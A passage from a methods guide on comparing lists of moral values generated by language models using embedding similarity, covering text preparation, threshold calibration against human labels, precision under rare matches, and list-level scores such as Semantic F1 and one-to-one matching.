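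In the simple model above, a part that all items share equally cannot affect this measure, because it shrinks the gap and the spread by the same factor. The 15% loss must therefore have another cause, such as common words that were unevenly spread across topics or that carried some of the meaning. A score predicted only from surface features, such as shared words, shared openings and length, reproduced 83% of the original gap. Items on the same topic tend to share words, so wording and meaning are hard to separate.

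In the bus case, the half-of-items rule could delete "driver", which shows whose livelihood or autonomy is at stake. It is safer to write a short list of prefixes by hand and delete those.

Feng and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each item 30 times without the questionnaire's stock phrases and then averaged the embeddings. The gap between topics fell to 84% of its original size in their own questionnaire but grew by 7% and 27% in two public surveys. Rewriting removes template wording more thoroughly, but the model can change the meaning or add stock phrases of its own. If it turns "duty to tell the truth" into "honesty", any difference between the two is lost before their similarity is measured.

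### Rewriting every item into one frame

Zhu and Lazar compared criteria whose wording differed by author, and cosine reacts to sentence structure and verb choice as well as to moral content. Before computing any similarities, they rewrote every criterion by a fixed rule:

1. Delete the opening verb and any adverbs before it.
2. Put "Does the response consider" in front of what remains.
3. Leave the rest unchanged, including negations such as "not" and modal words such as "should" and "may".

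In the study, "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected" becomes "Does the response consider the stakeholders affected". The 0.70 threshold applies to text in this form, which is a good reason not to use it for bare value labels.

Deleting the opening verb from each criterion removes differences that sometimes matter. "Mentions the risk to passengers" and "weighs the risk to passengers" become identical, although the second requires more. This is harmless when a study only examines which considerations appear, but it would hide differences in how carefully a model handles them. The rule must also specify how to treat criteria that open with "Avoids", since deleting that verb would reverse their meaning.

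The frame also adds four words to every item. These words make up four fifths of "Does the response consider honesty" but only about a fifth of a 19-word criterion. The p in the formula is therefore probably larger for the short item, so a list of brief labels would gain more similarity than a list of long ones. The frame can make the inflation more equal when items are of similar length, but it doesn't reduce it. It suits rubric criteria better than value lists.

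A frame of only a word or two may improve the scores of short items. Ranjan tested this on 999 word pairs chosen to separate similar words from merely related ones. Putting "meaning:" before each word raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.50 to 0.67 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For the larger model in that series, "meaning:" raised it from 0.57 to 0.63, but "the word" lowered it to 0.49. The best frame varied between models, so a researcher would have to test several. These correlations measure how well the scores rank the pairs, and a frame that improves the ranking can still raise the scores of unrelated items.

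### Subtracting the average embedding

Researchers can also leave the text alone and remove the shared part from the vectors. If μ is the average of many embeddings, each embedding e becomes

$$e' = \frac{e - \mu}{\lVert e - \mu \rVert}$$

In the simple model, μ is close to s as long as the texts' own parts cancel out, so subtracting μ turns 0.70 back into 0.40. Published drops are sometimes much larger. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), arbitrary pairs of transportation research papers had a median cosine of 0.833. Subtracting the average, removing the strongest remaining direction and rescaling each dimension lowered it to −0.010. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), subtraction alone lowered the similarity between successive group averages from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

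Lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. Ren and colleagues tested a close variant, which removes only the component of each embedding that points along the average. On text classification tasks, it clearly helped 29 of 38 models and clearly hurt none, though their selection favoured models with large averages. In a closer comparison of five models, the change ranged from −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points. Whitening, which also evens out the spread in every direction, made all five worse by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

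The choice of texts to average matters more for moral lists. Subtracting an average over Wikipedia removes what the model adds to all texts but leaves the "duty to" template in place. To remove the template, the average must be over items in the same format from many different cases. Subtracting an average over one case would also remove part of any value that most of the answers mention, such as privacy in the bus case.

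Subtracting a set's own average also causes a problem when the set is small. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) notes that the subtraction leaves the set's vectors with one fewer dimension. With only two items, the two resulting vectors point in exactly opposite directions and score −1, however similar the items were. With the nine values of the bus example, the subtraction alone would make the average score about −0.125.

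Rescaling to length 1 after the subtraction can reverse a finding. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment in which writers who had seen an AI-generated idea wrote stories that were more alike than those of unaided writers. Raw cosines from three embedding models all gave the same result. After subtraction and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the unaided ones under all three models, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so the subtraction left them with shorter vectors, which rescaling then stretched to length 1. For the same reason, a prompt that produces conventional values could appear to produce more varied values than it does.

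An alternative is to embed the template by itself and subtract that embedding from each item's. *CASE* (2025) similarly subtracts a condition's embedding when comparing sentences with respect to that condition, which leaves the vectors more spread out. Subtracting the template avoids averaging over a small set, but it assumes that template and content add together in the embedding. For short value lists, editing the text is the better first choice, because anyone can read the edited items and see what was removed.

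### Testing with random pairs

Two tests show whether the preparation has worked. The first, the random-pair test, measures how similar unrelated items score in a given format. Researchers pair items from different cases, such as "duty to follow traffic laws" and "duty to maintain a professional relationship with your boss", and compute the cosines of a few hundred pairs. In the simple model, the average cosine is p. This average also depends on the embedding model, as Tacheny (2026) explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, so the result holds only for the model tested.

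The test needs two versions, one that pairs items from the same prompt and one that pairs items from different prompts. If the average similarities were 0.45 and 0.30 (invented figures), two runs of the same prompt would score 0.15 higher on average than runs of different prompts, for reasons unrelated to their values. The highest scores also matter, because if 5% of unrelated pairs passed the threshold, the 20 value pairs in the bus example would produce about one false match.

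Random pairs from different cases do not reflect the similarity added by a shared case. Researchers can include this effect by using pairs from the same case that annotators have judged different.

An earlier study by Liu found that comments in one political group became more alike after 2022, while those in another group changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis. The random replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups. For moral lists, researchers could run a similar test with their existing embeddings by replacing each value with a random one of similar length, from the same prompt but another case. If lists from one prompt still agree more than lists from different prompts, the format is producing at least part of the result.

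### Testing with swapped content

The second test changes first the content and then the template, keeping the other fixed each time. The scores here are invented.

| Pair | As written | Prefixes stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Same template, different content: duty to protect patient privacy / duty to protect passenger safety | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Different template, same content: duty to protect patient privacy / right to patient privacy | 0.68 | 0.85 |

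With the original wording, any threshold that accepts the second pair also accepts the first. After the shared wording is stripped, any threshold between 0.58 and 0.85 separates them. A real test would use many such pairs, and the best preparation would be the one that most often gives pairs with the same content a higher similarity than pairs with the same template.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) offers a model for building the pairs. Its dataset contains roughly 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks", along with a ChatGPT paraphrase of each original sentence. The same-grammar pairs share few words, so adding them to the test would show whether grammar alone raises the scores.

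The test matters most for long templates, because when two texts share most of their wording, even a decisive change in meaning may barely lower the cosine. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a 44-word sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. That is reasonable, because the meaning hardly changed, but a pair that differed by a negation scored 0.98.

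The preparation that works best has to be applied to every list in the study and to the pairs used to choose the threshold. Annotators should still see the original wording.

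## Setting the threshold from human judgments

The threshold determines how many values two lists appear to share. Researchers often take it from an earlier paper, or set it using judgments about something other than whether two values are the same, and then can't tell how many false and missed matches it produces on their own lists. Labelling a few hundred pairs from those lists lets them estimate both.

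### Where published thresholds come from

*GSM-SEM* (2026), a framework for generating variants of benchmark questions, filters out near-duplicates using a cosine cutoff of 0.85, which it describes as widely recognised. Two of the papers it cites in support were published in 2003 and 2011, before the current kind of embedding model existed. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) compares AI-written exam questions and calls 0.65 to 0.79 "high similarity", also following earlier papers. A pair at 0.70 would be highly similar on that scale but well below the *GSM-SEM* cutoff for duplicates. Both scales could suit their purposes, but neither shows how often people would call two moral values with a cosine of 0.70 the same.

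AegisShield is a tool that uses a language model to list security threats to a computer system. Grofsky (2025) evaluated it by comparing the threats it listed with those in 15 expert case studies. Grofsky gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for similarity thresholds and uses 0.70. To validate this choice, Grofsky ran the tool 30 times per case study and tested whether more than half of the runs contained at least one threat with a similarity of at least 0.70 to an expert's threat. Fourteen of the 15 case studies passed. However, the test doesn't use judgments of whether the matched threats are the same, so it can't show that 0.70 is the right threshold.

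The test is also easy to pass. The 450 runs produced 21,870 comparisons, about 49 per run. Suppose that none of the threats really matched but 2% of the pairs scored above 0.70 anyway. If the pairs were independent, about 63% of runs would contain at least one "match". In the data, 7% of the scores reached 0.70.

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, compared cosines with human judgments. They had language models simulate a technology forum and wanted to know whether the simulated topics resembled the real forum's. They first ran their embedding model on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, a general collection of pairs that people have rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine between 0.6 and 0.7 had a median human score of 0.60 out of 1, which the researchers describe as roughly equivalent but differing in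 important information. Pairs between 0.5 and 0.6 had a median of 0.42, meaning they shared some details but were not equivalent.

The researchers then counted two topics as matching if their cosine similarity was 0.50 or higher, and 99.6% of the simulated topics had a match. They had no human labels for pairs of forum topics. The results for single sentences may not apply here, because each topic's embedding averaged up to 200 threads and each simulated topic could match any of 140 real ones. One simulated topic about platform censorship matched a real topic about copyright and the TPP trade agreement with a cosine of 0.74. This study only required matching topics to have related subjects, so that match is reasonable, but it would not be if topics had to express the same moral value.

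Sorensen and colleagues set thresholds for moral items in particular. Their system lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation and removes repetition as follows:

1. A model generates 100 candidate items and scores the relevance of each.
2. The system goes through them from most to least relevant and drops any whose relevance is too low.
3. It compares each remaining candidate with the items of the same type that it has already kept.
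4. It keeps the candidate only if the two share few words and the highest cosine is below 0.53 for values, 0.63 for rights or 0.55 for duties.

The researchers chose these thresholds by searching for the settings that made the wording of the system's lists overlap most with that of GPT-4's lists for the same situations. People rated whether individual items were relevant and of good quality, but not whether two items were the same. Word overlap was also a weak guide, because removing the similarity checks lowered it only from 0.51 to 0.49. The three thresholds therefore provide little evidence about how similar two items must be to count as the same, or about whether rights need a higher threshold than duties.

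In the speeding example, "rule-following" and "law-abiding behavior" both survived, so their cosine must have been below 0.53. "Duty to follow traffic laws" also survived because the system never compared it with either value.

*Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification Using Generative Models* (Simig, Petroni and colleagues, 2022) used a model to write category labels for Amazon products. To credit labels that differed from the reference labels only in wording, it used BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, and set a threshold of 0.94 by checking it against human ratings of whether new labels were sensible. Of 142 new labels, 26 matched a reference label at this threshold, and 96% of those were sensible, compared with 59% of the rest. The 96% is not the precision of the matches, because a label can be sensible for a product without meaning the same as any reference label. The threshold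 also picked out only about 25 of the roughly 93 sensible labels. Because BERTScore is calculated differently, 0.94 cannot be reused as a cosine threshold.

### How rare matches lower precision

A calibration set also has to reflect how rare matches are. In an invented example, two lists of eight values have five in common, so 5 of the 64 possible pairs are the same and 59 are different. The threshold finds 85% of the same pairs (its recall) and wrongly accepts 5% of the different ones (its false-match rate).

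| | The two lists | A calibration set that is half "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairs | 5 | 50 |
| Different pairs | 59 | 50 |
| Expected true matches | 4.25 | 42.5 |
| Expected false matches | 2.95 | 2.5 |
| Precision | 59% | 94% |

The threshold is equally good at recognising each kind of pair in both columns. Precision falls from 94% to 59% only because the lists contain far more different pairs, each of which is a chance for a false match. If r is recall, f is the false-match rate and π is the base rate (the share of pairs that are the same), then

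$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

Longer lists reduce precision further. Two lists of 16 values with ten in common have twice as many same pairs as two lists of eight with five in common, but four times as many pairs overall, so precision at the same error rates falls to 41%. A prompt that asks for more values would produce a larger share of false matches, even if the embedding model handled the wording of those values equally well. Allowing each value to match only once removes some of these false matches.

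When two lists of eight items have five in common, reaching 90% precision at 85% recall requires a false-match rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, a calibration set with 100 non-matching pairs would contain less than one false match on average, too few to measure the rate.

A study that needs only the number of shared values can correct for the errors:

$$\text{true share of same pairs} = \frac{\text{share counted as same} - f}{r - f}$$

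In the example, the method counts an average of 7.2 of the 64 pairs as the same, a share of 0.1125. The corrected share is (0.1125 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.078, or 5 out of 64. The correction works for averages over many lists, but for a single pair of lists it can give a negative number. It does not identify which matches are false. It also assumes that r and f are the same for every group of lists compared, so researchers should check the error rates separately for each prompt.

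### Sampling and weighting the pairs

A good way to choose pairs for labelling is to divide the cosine range into bands, label a sample from each band, and weight the results by the number of pairs in each band. Labelling pairs at random is inefficient, because at this base rate only about 39 of 500 pairs would match. Labelling only high-scoring pairs would find more matches, but it wouldn't reveal those the method misses.

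The pairs should come from the study's own cases and prompts and use the same text preparation and embedding model. Annotators label them under the written rules, with pairs from all bands shuffled together so that a pair's position doesn't reveal its cosine.

In this invented study, there are 10,000 pairs across all the lists, and annotators label 100 from each of five bands:

| Cosine | Pairs in the study | Labelled | Judged the same | Estimated same pairs in the study |
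|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.40 | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 3,000 | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 1,300 | 100 | 15 | 195 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 500 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| 0.85 and above | 200 | 100 | 95 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 172 | 745 |

Each labelled pair in the top band represents two pairs in the study, while each one in the bottom band represents 50. At a threshold of 0.70, the unweighted sample gives a precision of 78% and a recall of 90%. Weighting lowers precision to 70% and recall to 66%. Recall drops this much because many of the missed matches are in the band just below the threshold, which the sample under-represents.

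The bottom band may still contain matches, even though annotators found none in their sample of 100. If 3% of its 5,000 pairs were matches, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. The band could therefore contain as many as 150 matches, which would lower recall at 0.70 from 66% to 55%. After a first round of labelling, it makes sense to label more pairs from large bands like this one and fewer from the top band, where the answer is already fairly clear.

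Researchers can then plot precision, recall and the false-match rate at every possible threshold, using the same weights. If the guide has a "near" label, they should plot the curves for both ways of counting it.

### Choosing by the cost of each error

The weighted counts at three thresholds in the invented study show the trade-off:

| Threshold | False matches | Missed matches | Precision | Recall |
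|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10 | 555 | 95% | 26% |
| 0.70 | 210 | 255 | 70% | 66% |
| 0.55 | 1,315 | 60 | 34% | 92% |

If false and missed matches are equally bad, 0.70 is the best of the three thresholds, with 465 errors in total. A threshold of 0.85 is best if a false match is three times as bad as a missed one, and 0.55 is best if a missed match is ten times as bad as a false one.

Whether false matches or missed matches are more serious depends on the researcher's claim. If the claim is that a model gives consistent answers, false matches are more serious because they make the answers look more consistent. If the claim is that a model overlooks values that experts mention, missed matches are more serious because each one can make a value look overlooked. A threshold that limits the more serious error leaves errors that mostly work against the claim.

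If only the total number of matches matters, another option is to choose a threshold at which false matches and missed matches roughly cancel out. At 0.70, the method counts 700 matches, close to the estimated 745, although 210 of the 700 are wrong. The errors would no longer cancel out if the base rate changed, so this threshold is a poor choice for comparing a prompt that produces short lists with one that produces long ones.

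Many researchers express the cost through an F score instead:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When β = 1, Fβ is the F1 score, and a smaller β gives more weight to precision. Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, represent the meaning of a sentence as questions and answers, such as who did what to whom. They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 against human judgments of equivalence and chose the one with the highest F0.5, which was 0.78. This threshold missed three in ten true matches (a recall of 0.70), but only about one in 25 of the matches it accepted was wrong (a precision of 0.96).

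Even the threshold that best fits human judgments may produce many errors. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) tests how well models extract hypotheses from research papers. It used a threshold of 0.89 for a Gemini embedding model because that gave the highest F1 on manually labelled pairs, but this F1 was only 0.72. If precision and recall were both 0.72, about 28% of the matches found would be wrong and about 28% of the true matches would be missed.

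F scores depend on the base rate too, so they should be calculated from the weighted counts. In the invented study, F1 at a threshold of 0.70 is 0.83 in the labelled sample and 0.68 after weighting.

### Testing the threshold on new cases

The threshold that does best on one set of labeled pairs does so partly by luck, so its error rates on that set will look too low. Researchers need to measure them again on pairs that were not used to choose the threshold. They should put all the pairs from a case in the same set, because those pairs share a subject and often share items. If "patient privacy" from the bus case appeared in both sets, the test would partly measure how well the threshold handles a phrase that was used to set it.

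The test set also has to be large enough. For a recall of r measured on n same pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1 - r)}{n}}$$

With 100 same pairs and a recall of 85%, the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If each pair of lists shares five values, collecting 100 same pairs takes at least 20 pairs of lists, preferably from 20 different cases.

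Uncertainty about the false-match rate affects precision more than uncertainty about recall does. In the example with two lists of eight, raising recall from 78% to 92% raises precision only from 57% to 61%. A false-match rate of 5% measured on 100 pairs labeled different has a margin of about 4 points either way, and precision falls from 91% to 44% across that range. A calibration set therefore needs many pairs labeled different as well as many labeled the same, especially pairs that score near the threshold.

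These formulas assume that pairs are independent and equally weighted, so they give too narrow a margin when the pairs come from a few cases or from bands of very different sizes. Bootstrapping estimates the margin better. Researchers draw cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with. They then recalculate precision and recall with the weights, and repeat the process about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the range to report.

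### Separate thresholds for values, rights and duties

A single threshold could be too strict for one type of item and too lenient for another, so different types could need different thresholds. Sharing the words "duty to" or "right to" raises the similarity of two items, and stakeholder mentions such as "the driver" and "the patient" differ from value statements in other ways.

However, every additional threshold needs its own labels. Under the labelling guide, it doesn't matter whether an item is a value, a right or a duty, so a study that follows the guide also has to compare values with duties. The three types make six combinations, three within a type and three across types. At 100 pairs labelled "same" for each combination, the study would need 600 such pairs before any testing.

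It is usually better to strip the prefixes first and start with one threshold for all three types. If recall or the false-match rate still differs between types by more than the margin of error, separate thresholds are worth the extra labelling. Stakeholders should have their own threshold from the start, because annotators judge them by a different rule (whether two mentions refer to the same person or group).

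### Using a probability instead of a cutoff

A threshold of 0.70 treats a pair at 0.71 and a pair at 0.95 as equally certain matches. Researchers can keep the difference by fitting a curve that converts each cosine s into a probability that people would judge the pair the same:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

The fitting procedure sets a and b so that the probabilities match the weighted labels as closely as possible. For the invented study, a = 15 and b = −11.1 would fit well. They give probabilities of 0.02, 0.15, 0.63 and 0.94 at the midpoints of the top four bands, where annotators judged 2%, 15%, 60% and 95% of the pairs the same.

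This is most useful for counting. Four pairs with a cosine of 0.775 have an expected total of about 2.5 matches, while a threshold counts either all four or none of them. Adding up the probabilities over many lists therefore gives a better estimate of how many values they share. The probabilities also make the choice by cost simple. If a false match costs c_F and a missed match costs c_M, counting a pair as the same is the cheaper choice when

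$$p \ge \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If false matches and missed matches are equally bad, the cutoff is a probability of 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if false matches are three times as bad as missed ones, and falls to 0.09 if missed matches are ten times as bad as false ones. Readers who weigh the two errors differently from the researchers can apply their own cutoff to the published probabilities.

Tacheny fitted this curve and two more flexible ones to human similarity ratings for 5,749 sentence pairs, using six embedding models. On new pairs, the average gap between scores and ratings was 0.04 to 0.36 for raw cosines and at most 0.04 after fitting. The three curves did almost equally well. With only a few hundred labels, the simple curve is probably the safest, since a more flexible one is more likely to fit chance variation.

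The fitted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, so a curve fitted to a general benchmark is unlikely to give the right probabilities for moral values. Benchmark ratings also measure how similar two sentences are, rather than the probability that people would call them the same. For example, a score of 0.60 on the STS Benchmark means that two sentences are moderately similar.

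Fitting can't correct the order of the pairs either, because the curve always rises and so gives a pair with a higher cosine a higher probability. With the invented scores from the bus case, livelihood and autonomy (0.83) would get a probability of 0.79, while truth-telling and honesty (0.61) would get 0.12. Probabilities like these can be right on average and still badly wrong about particular values. A plain cutoff is therefore good enough for a study that has to name the values two lists share, since the study must make a yes-or-no decision about each pair anyway.

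### Leaving a middle band undecided

Another possibility is to use two thresholds, accepting pairs above the higher one, rejecting pairs below the lower one, and having a person read the rest. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, one wrong extraction had a cosine of 0.875, just below the threshold of 0.89. The original hypothesis was that offering people an alternative option would create a competing, covert influence on them. The extracted hypothesis also mentioned covert influences, but it was about how people respond to political conspiracy statements. A slightly higher score would have made the two a match, although anyone who read them would see the difference.

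The review band should contain the pairs for which guessing has a higher expected loss than review. If either error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.1, the band covers match probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. In the invented study, this corresponds to similarity scores from roughly 0.55 to 0.85 and includes 1,800 pairs. Accepting everything above the band produces about 10 false matches, and rejecting everything below it misses about 60 true ones. At the 12 seconds per judgment recorded in *GENIE*, one person could review the 1,800 pairs in six hours, though moral cases would take longer. A judge model could do the first reading.

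Reviewing the whole band is unnecessary if the study reports only totals. The labelled sample already gives an estimate that 495 of the 1,800 pairs are the same, and labelling more would mainly narrow the margin of error. The full review is worthwhile if the study reports which values appear in both answers to a particular case, because the sample doesn't show which of the unlabelled pairs are the same.

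## Scoring agreement between two whole lists

A threshold decides whether two items match, but claims about consistency or overlap concern whole lists. To score two lists, researchers also need a rule for items that resemble several items on the other list. Different rules can produce very different scores from the same cosines.

### One example, four kinds of score

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to share its records with a research company, and a model names two moral values in each of two runs. The cosines in this example are invented.

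| | confidentiality of records | transparency towards patients |
|---|---|---|
| patient privacy | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| data security | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The first run, which is the reference list, contains privacy and data security. The second contains confidentiality and transparency. The threshold is 0.70. People would accept only the pair privacy and confidentiality, because data security is also about theft and loss, and transparency means telling patients what happens to their records. One of the two values in each list therefore has a match, so precision, recall and F1 should all be 0.50.

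The simplest score counts the items on each list that have at least one partner at or above the threshold. All four items do, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.00. Privacy and confidentiality each partner with two items, which this rule allows.

Averaging the best matches needs no threshold. For each item on one list, researchers take its highest cosine with any item on the other list, then average the results:

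$$\text{BestMatch}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{b \in B}\cos(a, b)$$

Here |A| is the number of items on list A. If A is the reference list, BestMatch(A, B) is the soft recall and BestMatch(B, A) is the soft precision. *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) combines the two with the usual F1 formula. In the example, soft recall is (0.80 + 0.74)/2 = 0.77, soft precision is (0.80 + 0.72)/2 = 0.76, and F1 is about 0.76.

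The score depends on the scale, so 0.76 doesn't mean that the lists share 76% of their values. Chochlakis and colleagues convert cosines to 0.5 + cos/2 to avoid negative numbers, which would raise the score to 0.88. They also suggest squaring or cubing similarities so that weak ones count for less, and cubing the original cosines would lower the score to 0.45. The score also depends on the language model. In *Neural Keyphrase Generation*, Kundu, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) used the same averaging on lists of keyphrases (short phrases that describe a document's topics). One pair of lists scored 0.23, 0.26 or 0.49, depending on which of three models they used. Soft scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

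Fränti and Mariescu-Istodor (2023), in *Soft precision and recall*, start from the size of each list instead. Their measure uses soft cardinality, an estimate of how many different things a list contains:

$$\text{card}(A) = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{\sum_{j}\text{sim}(a_i, a_j)}$$

The inner sum includes an item's similarity to itself, which is 1. An item unlike all the others therefore counts as one, and two identical items count as half each. The overlap between two lists is

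$$\text{card}(A \cap B) = \text{card}(A) + \text{card}(B) - \text{card}(A \cup B)$$

where A ∪ B is the two lists joined together. Dividing the overlap by card(A) gives recall, and dividing it by card(B) gives precision.

The calculation also needs the cosines within each list. Suppose the cosine is 0.60 between privacy and security, and 0.50 between confidentiality and transparency. The sizes of the two lists are then 1.250 and 1.333, the size of the joined list is 1.396, and the overlap is 1.187. Recall is 0.95, precision is 0.89 and F1 is 0.92.

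If both of those cosines were 0.30, F1 would be 1.01. The joined list would have a size of 1.530, smaller than either list alone (1.538), which can't happen with ordinary sets. One of Fränti and Mariescu-Istodor's examples, with three reference keywords and seven predicted ones, has a recall of 1.09 for the same reason. They point out that researchers can cap the values, but a cap would only hide the problem.

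A more serious problem is that soft cardinality undercounts the different values in a moral list, which often have fairly high cosines because they concern the same case. Eight different values with pairwise cosines of 0.60 would count as only 1.5 items. The method works better when different items are clearly dissimilar. Fränti and Mariescu-Istodor tested it on misspelled names of three countries, using a measure of spelling similarity. When all three names were present in both lists, soft precision and recall averaged 0.87 and 0.89. A cutoff of 0.8 gave 0.48 for both, but nobody had calibrated that cutoff for such heavy misspelling.

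In one-to-one matching, each item can match at most once. The greedy version matches the pair with the highest cosine, removes both items, and repeats until no remaining pair reaches the threshold. In the hospital example, it matches privacy with confidentiality. That leaves security and transparency, whose cosine of 0.40 is below the threshold. With one match, the F1 is 0.50, the same result people would reach.

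The Hungarian algorithm, which H. W. Kuhn published in 1955, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing privacy with confidentiality and security with transparency gives 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20. The algorithm instead pairs privacy with transparency and security with confidentiality, which gives 0.72 + 0.74 = 1.46. Both pairs pass the threshold, so the lists are scored as fully agreeing, even though the pairing leaves out privacy and confidentiality, the only pair that people accept.

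| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any partner at 0.70 or above | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average best match | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Soft cardinality | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| One-to-one, greedy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-to-one, Hungarian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Greedy matching can also pair the wrong items. Suppose one run lists "honesty" and "keeping patients informed", and the other lists "truthfulness" and "openness with patients". People would match honesty with truthfulness, and keeping patients informed with openness. Suppose those pairs have cosines of 0.80 and 0.75, while honesty and openness have 0.82 and the remaining two items have 0.55. Greedy matching takes honesty and openness first, and then finds no second match because 0.55 is too low. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total cosine, so it picks both correct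 pairs, which total 1.55 rather than 1.37.

A possible fix is to replace each cosine with its excess over the threshold, or with zero if it falls short, before running the Hungarian algorithm. In the hospital example, the correct pair then has a total of 0.10 and the crossed pairing has 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. In the honesty example, the two correct pairs total 0.15, against 0.12 for the alternative. The change also stops the algorithm from giving up a match to gain two pairs that both fall just below the threshold. Two invented examples are weak evidence, so researchers should test the fix on lists matched by hand.

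### What the tests of Semantic F1 found

Chochlakis and colleagues first tested their score, Semantic F1, on artificial data. They arranged 24 labels in a circle, with similar labels close together, and replaced correct labels with others a fixed number of steps away. Ordinary F1 was almost the same whether the replacements were one step away or eight, while Semantic F1 fell steadily with distance. This is unsurprising because Semantic F1 used the same circle to measure similarity.

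The tests with wrong similarities are more informative. With a mix of 20% true similarities and 80% random noise, Semantic F1 still separated near misses from far ones about as well as ordinary F1 did. With completely shuffled similarities, the separation disappeared.

A systematic error did more harm than partial noise. In another test, the labels lay on two circles, and jumping from one to the other was a serious mistake. The similarity measure used straight-line distance, which placed the circles almost on top of each other. Semantic F1 then became as insensitive to jumps between the circles as ordinary F1.

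Embedding models are likely to make systematic errors of this sort on moral lists, since they tend to score related values as similar. Chochlakis and colleagues cite "doctor" and "patient", which have similar embeddings even though confusing one with the other should earn little credit. Averaging over more lists wouldn't remove these errors.

They also tested Semantic F1 on Reddit comments labelled with six moral foundations (broad kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty). They took the similarities between foundations from correlations in an earlier cross-cultural study. They trained a classifier ten times with Semantic F1 and ten times with ordinary F1, stopping each run when that score was highest on a development set. On new comments, stopping by Semantic F1 gave better results on four of seven measures, two of them by a statistically significant margin, and stopping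 by ordinary F1 gave better results on the other three, one of them significantly.

This is weak evidence for using Semantic F1 on free-text values. The classifier chose from six fixed labels, and the experiment tested when to stop training, not whether the score matches people's judgments of how similar two lists are. Most of the comments also had no moral label. Semantic F1 is 1 when both lists are empty and 0 when only one is, so the average could depend heavily on how well the classifier recognises comments without moral content. Chochlakis and colleagues add that people in different cultures relate the foundations differently, so similarities from one population can build that population's views into the score.

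The results for emotions are more favourable. Six language models labelled emotions in conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, and the researchers used the labels to predict whether the persuasion worked. In one comparison, the models' Semantic F1 on a separate emotion dataset almost perfectly predicted how useful their labels were for this prediction, while ordinary F1 did not. Near misses therefore seem to be informative, at least for emotions, although six models are a small sample.

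### One value split into several items

Chochlakis and colleagues object to one-to-one matching because it has to discard items when the lists differ in length. Suppose one run on the bus case lists "public safety", and the other lists "safety of the passengers" and "safety of other road users". One-to-one matching credits only one of the two narrower items, so precision is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67, even though the second run covers everything in the first. Average best match would credit both. Kundu and colleagues give a real example, where "web search engine" on one list corresponds to "world wide web" and "search engine" on the other.

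Chochlakis and colleagues show that letting leftover items match their nearest neighbour after the one-to-one step, as the extended Hungarian score does, can hide a missing group of labels. They built reference lists with labels from two unrelated groups, and prediction lists with labels from only one of them. Adding more predictions from that group raised the extended Hungarian score, even though the other group was still missing. Semantic F1 also rose, but less. Cubing the similarities removed the effect for Semantic F1 but not for the Hungarian score.

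This experiment is stronger evidence against the extension than against one-to-one matching itself. Without the extension, leftover items score zero, so adding them lowers precision. One-to-one matching also stops a broad item such as "everyone's well-being" from matching five narrower values and making a one-item list look complete. It is also a good choice for studies that report how many values two runs share, because each shared value should count once.

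Researchers then need to treat the split items separately. If one list contains both "honesty" and "truthfulness", they can merge the two under the labelling guide before comparing that list with the other. They can't merge passengers with other road users, because these are different concerns, even though both belong to public safety.

The counting rules in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) are useful for such cases. Annotators compared generated lists of arguments with reference lists. They counted the reference items that the generated list covered, with half a point for partial coverage, and separately counted the distinct statements in the generated list.

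One of their examples has four reference arguments against mandatory childhood vaccination and five generated ones. The generated list covers three of the four reference arguments, missing the one that vaccines aren't necessary for children's health, so coverage is 0.75. It contains only 3.5 distinct statements, because two items are about side effects and an item about religious beliefs partly overlaps with one about free choice, so redundancy is 1 − 3.5/5 = 0.30. A single F1 score would combine the missing argument with the repetition, which are different faults.

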